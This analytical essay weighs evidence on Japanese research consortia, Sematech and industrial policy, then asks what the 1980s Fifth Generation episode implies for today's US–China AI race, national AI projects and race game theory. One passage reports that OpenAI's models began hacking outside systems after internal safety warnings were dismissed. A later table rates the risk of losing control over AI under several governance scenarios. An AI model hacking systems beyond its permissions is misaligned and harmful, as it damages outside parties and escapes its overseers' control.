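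Economists have two main ways to separate a consortium's effect from other causes of a firm's progress. They can follow each firm over time, which controls for lasting differences between strong and weak firms. They can also compare members' progress with that of firms outside the consortium, which controls for a boom in the whole field. Neither method helps much if officials choose firms that were about to improve anyway.

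### Japanese consortia

Sakakibara collected data on 237 consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1959 and 1992, in which 1,171 companies took part. After 1961 the government cut back its research subsidies to individual firms, so a firm that wanted substantial support had to work with others. Consortia also offered companies a way to learn what their competitors knew. American companies could do this by hiring competitors' staff, but lifetime employment prevented it in Japan.

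She and the economist Lee Branstetter studied whether firms got more out of their research when they took part in more consortia. *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997) found that frequent participants spent more on research and also got more patents for the same spending. The study counted patents that Japanese firms obtained in the United States, where they usually filed only their more promising ideas because each application had to be translated and rewritten. Sakakibara summarises the result as a gain of 4 to 8 per cent in patents per dollar of research for each extra project a firm joined in a year.

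The supplementary tables for the journal version, by Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998), contain smaller estimates. When they allowed for changes that affected all firms in a given year, the estimated gain in a firm's patents from an extra project was 2.9 per cent. When they also compared each firm only with itself, the gain fell to 2.3 per cent, on the edge of statistical significance, and the effect on research spending fell from 1.4 per cent to almost nothing. But there was little variation to measure within each firm, because the number of consortia it belonged to hardly changed from one year to the next. The margin of error for research spending was just wide enough to include the original 1.4 per cent.

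Their second study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), examined whether firms patented more in the technology that a consortium was trying to advance. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's goals to patent categories, which produced usable data on about 145 consortia that began between 1980 and 1992. Branstetter and Sakakibara compared the members with other Japanese firms that were strong in research but had not joined.

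Consortium members and similar outsiders both patented more after a consortium began. The government may have chosen fields that were already promising, or the outsiders may have learned from the consortium's work. In the simpler comparison, members filed about 63 per cent more patents than similar outsiders in the year the consortium started. Joint research can hardly have produced that many inventions so quickly. Much of the difference probably arose because the firms that joined already tended to patent more.

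The members' lead shrank to about 14 per cent by the eighth year and then grew again. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms were holding inventions back. Until 1990, patents that came directly from the joint research usually belonged to the consortium, so a firm could gain by waiting until the consortium ended and then filing in its own name. Firms may also have needed those years to develop the results in their own laboratories.

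When the researchers followed each firm over time and compared members with outsiders, members gained only about 5 per cent. This is their most trustworthy estimate of the overall effect, but it may still be too high. Companies said they often ran their own parallel projects when a consortium's technology looked commercially promising. The data did not include spending on these projects, so some of the extra patents may have come from extra money rather than cooperation.

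### Which consortia worked better

Branstetter and Sakakibara measured how similar two firms' technology was by comparing the firms' patents, and how directly the firms competed by counting how often they met in 591 product markets. The researchers took most of the other features from a survey of research managers.

| Feature of the consortium | Members' patenting | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Members work on similar technology | higher | holds in every test |
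| Members sell competing products | lower | not significant in the strictest test |
| Research is more basic | higher | strong, but from a smaller sample |
| Research is more centralised | no clear effect | smaller sample |
| Members come from many industries | lower | not significant once other features are included |
| Budget is larger | little effect | budgets poorly measured |

Firms with similar technology can more easily use one another's results, but direct competitors have less reason to cooperate because doing so also strengthens their rivals. The quarrels in MITI's supercomputer project fit this second claim, though the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak.

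Branstetter and Sakakibara conclude that a consortium's design matters more than its budget. But they knew only each consortium's total budget, and generally had to assume that the members shared it equally and spent the same amount each year. They acknowledge that errors of this kind tend to make money look less important than it is.

By these standards ICOT's design was fairly good. Its research was far from products, and the companies that lent it staff had similar technical skills, although they were direct rivals. But patents would be a poor measure of its work, much of which was software that MITI gave away. ICOT's budget was also more than five times the average in the study.

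Sakakibara's survey measured some effects that patent data don't. In 398 responses, research managers said the main benefits were intangible, such as training researchers and making their companies more aware of research. ICOT's evaluators wrote something similar about its trained researchers. The managers did not mention turning the results into products as a main benefit, rated the typical project a modest success, and did not think consortia were critical to their competitive position. Sakakibara also found no clear link between whether an industry had consortia and how competitive it was.

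A later study of robotics alone found a larger effect. According to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), Sébastien Lechevalier and two colleagues found that Japanese firms' robotics research became 13 per cent more productive after the firms took part in government consortia. Robotics may have suited joint research unusually well, so this figure does not contradict the lower average across all fields.

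### Sematech and research spending

Irwin and Klenow (1996) asked in *High-tech R&D subsidies* whether Sematech led American chip makers to do more research or let them do the same research for less money. The consortium spent about $200 million a year, and the Pentagon paid just under half. Each member contributed 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

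If the subsidy persuaded firms to pay for research that also helped their competitors, a member's total research spending could have risen by up to 1 per cent of its sales. But if the firms were mostly sharing work that each would otherwise have done separately, their spending should have fallen. Irwin and Klenow argue that only the first effect justifies a subsidy, because firms that save money by working together have enough reason to do so without one.

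Irwin and Klenow used the accounts of 71 American chip firms from 1970 to 1993. Members' research spending rose from 10.5 per cent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 per cent afterwards. Other firms' spending rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent, perhaps partly because new firms were replacing older ones that did less research. After adjusting for each firm's age and past spending and for industry-wide changes, they estimated that membership reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 per cent of sales. A typical reduction of 1.4 per cent of sales amounted to about $300 million a year, or 9 per cent of the industry's research spending.

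The reduction was three times the government's annual subsidy. If the estimate is right, American companies and the government together spent less on chip research than they would have without Sematech. They may still have learned as much, since sharing research is meant to avoid duplicate work. Sematech was a response to Japanese competition, so the example also shows that a country can respond to a rival without spending more on research overall.

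The data covered only six of the 14 founding members, because the study left out companies such as IBM whose main business was not chips. Irwin and Klenow could also measure only the difference between members and other firms. If the other firms had increased their research to keep up with Sematech, the result would have looked the same as a cut by its members. When Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 companies, five replied. Three said that Sematech had not changed their research spending, and two said that it had let them spend less.

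*SEMATECH Revisited*, a later reassessment, calls the estimated effect small and only marginally significant, which seems too harsh. Nine per cent of an industry's research is a large amount, and the main estimates are two and a half to four times their standard errors. But because the data include only six members, those standard errors probably understate the true uncertainty.

Sematech's effect on the success of its members is less clear. Relative to other firms, members' profits rose by 5 to 7 per cent of sales, but by less as a share of assets. Productivity figures varied too much to show an effect. Intel, which paid Sematech about $17 million a year, believed that better production methods had saved it $200 million to $300 million. Three other members had left by early 1993, complaining that Sematech was giving grants to equipment makers instead of developing ways to make more advanced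 chips. The falling dollar, the chip agreement with Japan and the shift from memory to microprocessors may explain most of the American industry's recovery in these years.

### Aid to whole industries

The Japanese government also helped whole industries with cheap loans, tax relief, subsidies and protection from imports. In the 1980s many people believed that officials had used these tools to move money and workers into the industries with the best prospects. Beason and Weinstein (1993) tested this belief in *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)*, which a journal published in 1996.

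Beason and Weinstein measured how much more help an industry received than the average. Pinkovskiy (2008) explains in *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade* that help given to every industry gives investors no reason to prefer one over another. Beason and Weinstein found that an unusually large share of the help went to slow-growing industries and to industries where larger-scale production did not lower costs. The help did attract workers and capital, but they found no evidence that it raised productivity. The help seems to have gone mainly to industries with political influence.

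Marginal Revolution's *Chinese Industrial Policy is Failing* (2022) quotes a later account that calls this study an important turning point in the debate. The study is strong evidence against the claim that Japanese officials generally picked winners. It is weaker evidence that the help did no good, because the slow-growing industries that received help might have done even worse without it.

Pinkovskiy, then a student at Columbia University, repeated the analysis for 1992 to 1998 and again found no reliable link between government help and productivity. He had only 20 industries, so leaving out one or two could change the result. Mining received by far the largest tax advantage, yet its productivity fell. When he excluded it, each percentage point of tax advantage was associated with about 0.8 points of extra productivity growth. This apparent benefit disappeared when he also excluded the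 machinery industries. The tax records grouped these industries together, so he could not tell whether the relief had gone to electrical machinery, which was doing very well, or to general machinery, which was doing badly.

These categories are too broad to support many conclusions about computing. Pinkovskiy's data have no separate category for computers or chips, and the closest is electrical machinery. Even if the Fifth Generation project had succeeded completely, its effect in the 1980s would have been far too small to show up in figures for an industry of that size.

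### South Korea, China and the chip industry

The economists Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik reviewed more recent research in 2023. They argue that most older studies found only correlations. Newer studies examine why a government acted when it did, and are on the whole more favourable to industrial policy.

In a 2025 study, Lane examined South Korea's promotion of heavy industries such as steel, shipbuilding, chemicals and electronics between 1973 and 1979. The United States had begun to withdraw troops from the country, and South Korea's leaders wanted to be able to make their own weapons. This reason for choosing the industries did not depend on how well they had been doing, which reduces the problem of selection. Lane compared them with other manufacturing industries before, during and after the programme. The chosen industries grew more and became stronger exporters, the industries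 that bought their products also benefited, and many of the gains lasted after the support ended.

Lane's findings on South Korea are much better evidence for state direction than anything in the studies of Japanese industries. But South Korea was mostly trying to catch up, and its authoritarian government had great power over banks and companies. Lane also compared industries within one country, so the study cannot fully show whether the whole economy gained. The favoured industries may have taken money and workers from the others.

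The evidence from China is less favourable. Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren studied subsidies to Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2018. They found that the money tended to go to less productive firms, whose productivity then grew more slowly than other firms'. Subsidies for research and innovation did no better. Selection could explain part of this result, as it could in Japan, because a local government may subsidise a struggling firm to save jobs.

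In a 2024 study of the chip industry, Pinelopi Goldberg and several colleagues, including Juhász and Lane, found that government support had been vital to the industry's growth in many countries. China's subsidies were large but not exceptional for the size of its market. The study's preliminary estimates suggest that what factories in one country learn from experience spreads significantly to other countries. A government that subsidises chips to get ahead of a rival may therefore help the rival too, unless its companies can keep what they learn to themselves.

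### Foreign rivals and single projects

To measure race pressure, a study would have to show how a programme in one country changed spending in another. Sakakibara's data cover only Japanese firms. Irwin and Klenow estimate what Sematech's members did, but not whether Japanese firms then spent more on their own research. A proper test would need many announcements like the one in Tokyo in 1981, and several other countries' budgets before and after each one, but computing has had only a few such announcements.

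Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley studied the space race, using information about early Soviet space technology to predict which parts of American industry would receive money from NASA. The money helped manufacturers in space-related industries about as much as other government spending usually does. Their method relies on the United States reacting to the Soviet Union, but they did not estimate how the Soviet Union reacted in turn.

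Averages are also a poor guide to a single ambitious project. If one consortium in 20 doubled its members' patents and the other 19 achieved nothing, the average gain would be 5 per cent, the same as if all 20 had raised patents by 5 per cent. A government deciding whether to pay for another ICOT would want to know how likely a large success is. A sample of 145 consortia, most of them much smaller than ICOT, is too small to give a good estimate.

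## How far the 1980s record applies to competition over AI today

American worries about China today sound much like the worries about Japan in the 1980s. Frey (2025), in *How America outcompeted Japan*, recalls best-selling books about Japanese dominance and a television documentary called "Losing the War to Japan". The Mercatus Center's *'Japan Inc.' and Other Tales of Industrial Policy Apocalypse* makes the same comparison, though it grants that some of the complaints about China have merit. Japan never took over, so the comparison is reassuring. Applied to AI, it depends on an argument in three steps:

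1. The state-directed programmes of the 1980s that aimed beyond known technology stalled.
2. Today's state programmes resemble them in the ways that mattered.
3. So lasting race pressure comes mainly from commerce.

The conclusion does not follow from the other two claims alone. A programme that eventually stalls may frighten other governments for years first. The argument also needs evidence that companies keep up the pressure on one another and that governments add little to it.

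### Why the programmes of the 1980s stalled

Japan and the United States both kept funding their programmes after giving up the goal that had justified them, general machine intelligence. Because both countries did this, it is hard to blame the continued funding on one bad design or one stubborn ministry.

But the Lisp machine makers, private companies with no ten-year plan, failed too. Perhaps artificial intelligence stalled regardless of who funded it. If so, the record is weak evidence about state funding, and even weaker now that the methods work. This objection is serious because no programme of the period, public or private, reached general machine intelligence, so none can serve as a comparison.

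People who favour a national AI project prefer a precedent from the 1940s, the Manhattan Project. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, reports that the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The project to build the atomic bomb and the later programme to land on the moon were both state-directed, and both reached goals that nobody had reached before. But their engineers had advantages that ICOT lacked. They could use physics to predict roughly what would work, while ICOT had no comparable theory of reasoning, and everybody would know when they had succeeded.

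AI today falls somewhere in between. Developers can generally expect a better model if they train it with more computing power, but Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that a model's new abilities can surprise even the people who built it. A government could therefore plan a project's size fairly well but would have trouble predicting its results.

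### A difference in scale

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate, its sales would cover the entire cost of the Fifth Generation project in about eight hours, or about a day if that cost is tripled as a generous allowance for inflation.

| Item | Million dollars | Multiple of the Fifth Generation's cost |
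|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, 11 years | 417 | 1 |
| Strategic Computing, 10 years | 1,000 | 2.4 |
| China's national chip fund, third phase | 47,500 | 114 |
| Nvidia's revenue, one quarter | 115,800 | 278 |

The table compares different kinds of money. The first two rows are research spending, the Chinese fund is capital to invest over several years, and Nvidia's revenue has to cover its costs. Even then, commercial revenue was far larger than the Japanese project's budget, with Intel's 1993 sales more than 20 times what MITI had spent on the project in 11 years.

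What customers pay for has changed more. In ICOT's day, people who wanted spreadsheets and word processors paid for the faster chips that overtook its machines. Data centres now supply about 93 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, and most of that data-centre revenue comes from demand for AI. It came to nearly $108 billion in three months, some 120 times the whole AI market of 1993.

When a technology already works for its users, their payments can finance the next version. Suppose a company has sales of $10 billion, spends half of that on development, and gains a dollar of yearly sales for each dollar it spends. Its sales will reach $15 billion after one year and $22.5 billion after two. Competitors have to keep up or lose customers, and nobody needs to approve a national plan. At ICOT, more spending brought in no money, and MITI had to get every increase from the Ministry of Finance.

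The process depends on how much development increases sales, though. If each dollar of development adds only 20 cents of sales, the same company's sales reach just $12.1 billion after two years, and its owners may question spending half its income on research. Much of today's spending also relies on investors who expect larger sales later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in September 2026, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors can change their minds faster than MITI did, so commercial race pressure may be much stronger than it was in the 1980s without being more permanent.

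### Japan's new aim

The planners of 1981 wanted a world lead for Japan. In November 2026, the Japanese government was preparing to declare that it aims to be a leading AI nation after the United States and China, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). Utusan Malaysia's *Jepun sasar muncul kuasa besar AI global selepas AS dan China* (2026) describes this aim as third place.

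The government will include the aim in Japan's three main national security documents, along with plans to rely less on foreign AI and to invest intensively in automated driving and "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. It also wants a technological advantage that makes Japan indispensable to other countries, similar to the "bargaining power" that the Fifth Generation planners hoped for. But in the outline that Jiji describes, the government adds money to fields in which companies are already working and leaves the technical goal to others, mentioning no particular machine or target speed.

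Japan may not have enough money to compete in AI today. The Jakarta Post's *Has Japan already capitulated in the great global AI race* (2025) cites a Japanese executive who says the country invests a tenth or a hundredth as much in research and development as the United States or China. That estimate is too vague to treat as a measurement. The article concludes that Japan should probably concentrate on using American companies' technology, which is similar to Ding's advice to spread technology widely.

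Japan also revises its plans much faster than it used to. ICOT kept its basic approach for ten years, whereas the government released a draft revision of its AI Basic Plan about six months after adopting the plan in December 2025. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, officials had in mind new models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that increased the risk of cyberattacks. The draft calls for cooperation with foreign governments and AI developers against misuse.

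### Chinese chips and computing capacity

China comes closest to setting a technical goal with its aim of making advanced chips at home. This became more urgent after the United States began restricting exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment in 2022. In May 2024, the Chinese government set up the third phase of its chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47.5 billion.

China's effort to make its own AI chips is mostly a catch-up goal, since Nvidia has shown that such chips can be made and sold. It also has committed users in Chinese AI companies, which need the chips. In both respects it resembles MITI's successful chip project more than ICOT. However, the companies in MITI's project could buy American equipment, while Chinese companies face restrictions on it. Domestic chipmakers also have less reason to improve when their customers cannot easily buy the best foreign chips, as happened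 in the Soviet computer industry.

The results of China's planning have been limited so far. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The estimate compares two sites, so it does not measure the gap between the two countries. It also cannot separate the effect of China's planning from that of American export controls. Without state support, the gap might be wider.

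ITIF's *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries* (2024) argues that the threat to the United States depends on whether China can develop products new to the world or mostly copies existing ones. The distinction is useful, but a country can worry a rival just by catching up. Japanese memory chips did far more damage to American companies than ICOT's novel machines did. China could therefore become a strong competitor without its government running a successful frontier programme.

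### The White House accord

The American government talks about a race more openly than the Japanese government does. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) quotes the plan's statement that America is racing "to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". By 27 August 2026 the plan's 103 recommendations were at various stages of implementation, and agencies had issued grants, standards, model evaluations and requests for information. The recommendations are ways to help an existing industry, and none sets a technical target comparable to the inference speeds that DARPA set for its logic machines in May 1983.

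On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to what the one-page document calls "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was "a start". Basu notes that the document refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations.

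The accord is meant to restrain the companies, but it relies mostly on them to restrain themselves. Trump backed more data centres on the same occasion, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). A company could reasonably conclude that the government wanted it to be more careful and to keep building as fast as before.

Washington may also become a part-owner of AI companies. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, cites reports that senior officials had held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. The administration has already taken stakes or special rights in about a dozen other companies, and it used its rights in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. According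 to MIT Technology Review, Callon expected such conflicts whenever ministries and companies become partners. A government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial reason to want faster growth, so it could supervise the company less strictly.

Today's AI competition therefore bears only a weak resemblance to the 1980s in Japan and the United States, where companies choose their own designs. The resemblance is stronger in China, but a catch-up project is a better comparison there.

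### Companies under pressure

The evidence that AI companies are in a hurry is stronger than the evidence that competitors are the cause. Basu summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic warned in its leaked prospectus for selling shares that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while laying out a path to a value above $2 trillion. Competition would explain why companies continue despite such warnings, but so would ambition, or a sincere belief that the technology is safer in their hands than in anyone else's.

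Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, studied 43 role-playing games held between 2020 and 2024, in which players represented governments and AI companies. Those playing companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments, but often gave it low priority internally. Players usually managed to cooperate only when a government stepped in, through nationalisation or a partnership with the companies.

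The games cannot prove that a race would start by itself, because the rules had everyone trying to build transformative AI. The findings also rest on the recollections of three people who ran the games. But they suggest that commercial and national competition are hard to keep apart. Companies accounted for much of the speed of development in the games, and they tended to side with their own governments. Much of the danger came from governments, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

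Something similar happens outside the games. The essay *Please don't win the AI race* attributes the idea that America must win at all costs to the leading American AI companies, and says the Trump administration has now embraced it. The government is thus supporting an effort on which companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars each year. In 1983 officials and researchers cited Japan to get public money, whereas companies today can cite China to argue against regulation or for faster permits, even when they need no subsidy.

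Commerce probably accounts for most of the money and the day-to-day speed of the race. The third claim is right about the main source of pressure today, though for reasons that have little to do with ICOT's failures. It is less reliable as a forecast, because governments control exports, military orders and building permits, and could keep supporting the companies if investors lost interest.

### The case for one national project

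Some Americans want the government to do much more. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at practically every mental task. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* notes that this was the commission's top recommendation.

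Security is one of the better reasons for such a project. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether it should go ahead, cites a finding that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their models. Instead of buying the companies, the government could perhaps use the Defense Production Act to claim so much of the country's computing power that nobody else could train a leading model, though lawyers disagree about whether this would work in practice.

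Others mainly distrust the present owners. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not be left to oligarchs. Readers took this as a call for a bailout, and a few days later Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the government should expropriate the companies. Gibbons also worries that a few chief executives can each decide to release a model that might harm millions, and compares this to the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. The comparison also counts against a national project, which would give one president both powers.

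The R Street Institute objects that politicians would choose the firms and methods, and that firms would then compete for official favour instead of customers. ICOT's history supports the worry about choosing one method too early. But the institute gives private enterprise nearly all the credit for American computing, although federal agencies paid for most university research in the field. Frey (2025) applies the argument more widely in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*. The Soviet Union grew quickly for a time and then could not adapt to new technology, and Frey sees a similar danger in AI today, whether a state or a few large companies control it.

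Secrecy would also be a problem, because a project that kept its best models from the public would lose the millions of ordinary users who now find faults and pay for improvements. It would still have the armed forces as customers, but Strategic Computing had them too and still fell short of its goals.

### Mistaken beliefs about a close race

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a national project with three alternatives. In one, "threat of sabotage", countries hold one another back by threatening to damage rival projects.

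| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | high | low | high | high |
| Light regulation, much as now | high | high | medium | medium |
| Threat of sabotage | medium | low | high | medium |
| International ability to halt AI, then a halt | low | low | low | medium |

These ratings are judgements by Barnett and Scher, whose employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours a halt. They think a national project would keep dangerous models from terrorists but give other countries a reason to race or attack.

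Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, defeats its own purpose. They reason that if superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, its rivals have a strong reason to stop that country before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it can trust the other to do the same.

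A made-up example shows why beliefs matter so much. Suppose a government values the outcomes like this:

- 4 if both countries hold back
- 3 if it races alone
- 2 if both race
- 0 if it holds back while its rival races

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, a government gets 4*p* on average by holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, by racing. Holding back is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 80 per cent will hold back, because that is worth 3.2 and racing is worth 2.8. If an alarming but false report lowers its estimate to 50 per cent, it will race, because racing is then worth 2.5 and holding back is worth 2. The rival may notice and start racing too, which would make the report true.

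The result depends on the assumption that racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. If leaders value racing alone at 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the rival does, and trusting the rival gives them no reason to hold back. Katzke and Futerman answer that the winner might lose control of its own system, which would make winning worth much less, but this will not persuade leaders who think that risk is small.

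A mistaken belief about its lead can also affect how carefully a project works. Leaders who think they are six months ahead can spend three months testing a model for dangerous behaviour. If they are six months ahead but think the lead is only one month, they may skip the tests for fear of losing it, which adds risk even though they had time to test.

Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes a body to track other countries' progress, a board with the power to stop training, and formal checkpoints at which staff must show that it is safe to continue. ICOT's experience suggests that checkpoints may not be enough, since MITI never used the end of a stage to cut the project back. The Manhattan Project is a more worrying example, because the project's scientists had feared a German bomb, yet work continued after Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one.

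### What the misreading of Japan adds

The alarm of 1983 shows that better information does not always calm a government. Cooper and Kahn kept citing the Japanese threat even after their visit to Japan had reassured them. If a national AI project had its own office for tracking China, its staff might likewise be tempted to exaggerate the threat whenever the budget came up. An office that reported to someone outside the project would have less reason to do so.

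Exaggerating the Japanese threat had fairly mild consequences in the 1980s. It helped to get money for research, but it did not lead anyone to release a dangerous machine without testing it. The episode is good evidence that officials can misuse a foreign threat, but it is little help in judging how much danger they would accept because of one.

The 1980s record is also a weak guide to rivals whose products people can try. In 1983 Americans had to judge ICOT mainly by its plans, because its first workstation was only just starting up. Today anyone can give a publicly available Chinese model the same tests as an American one, and outside researchers can estimate the capacity of large data centres. Such evidence can justify fears about a rival as well as ease them. Americans who expected ICOT to overtake them were wrong, but those who worried about Japanese memory chips were right and had sales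 figures to support them.

Public products reveal only what a rival has chosen to release. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that people who rely on public information probably have an incomplete or mistaken picture of what is happening. If the leading countries moved their best work into secret national projects, officials would again have to judge a rival by its announced plans and whatever their own advisers chose to tell them.
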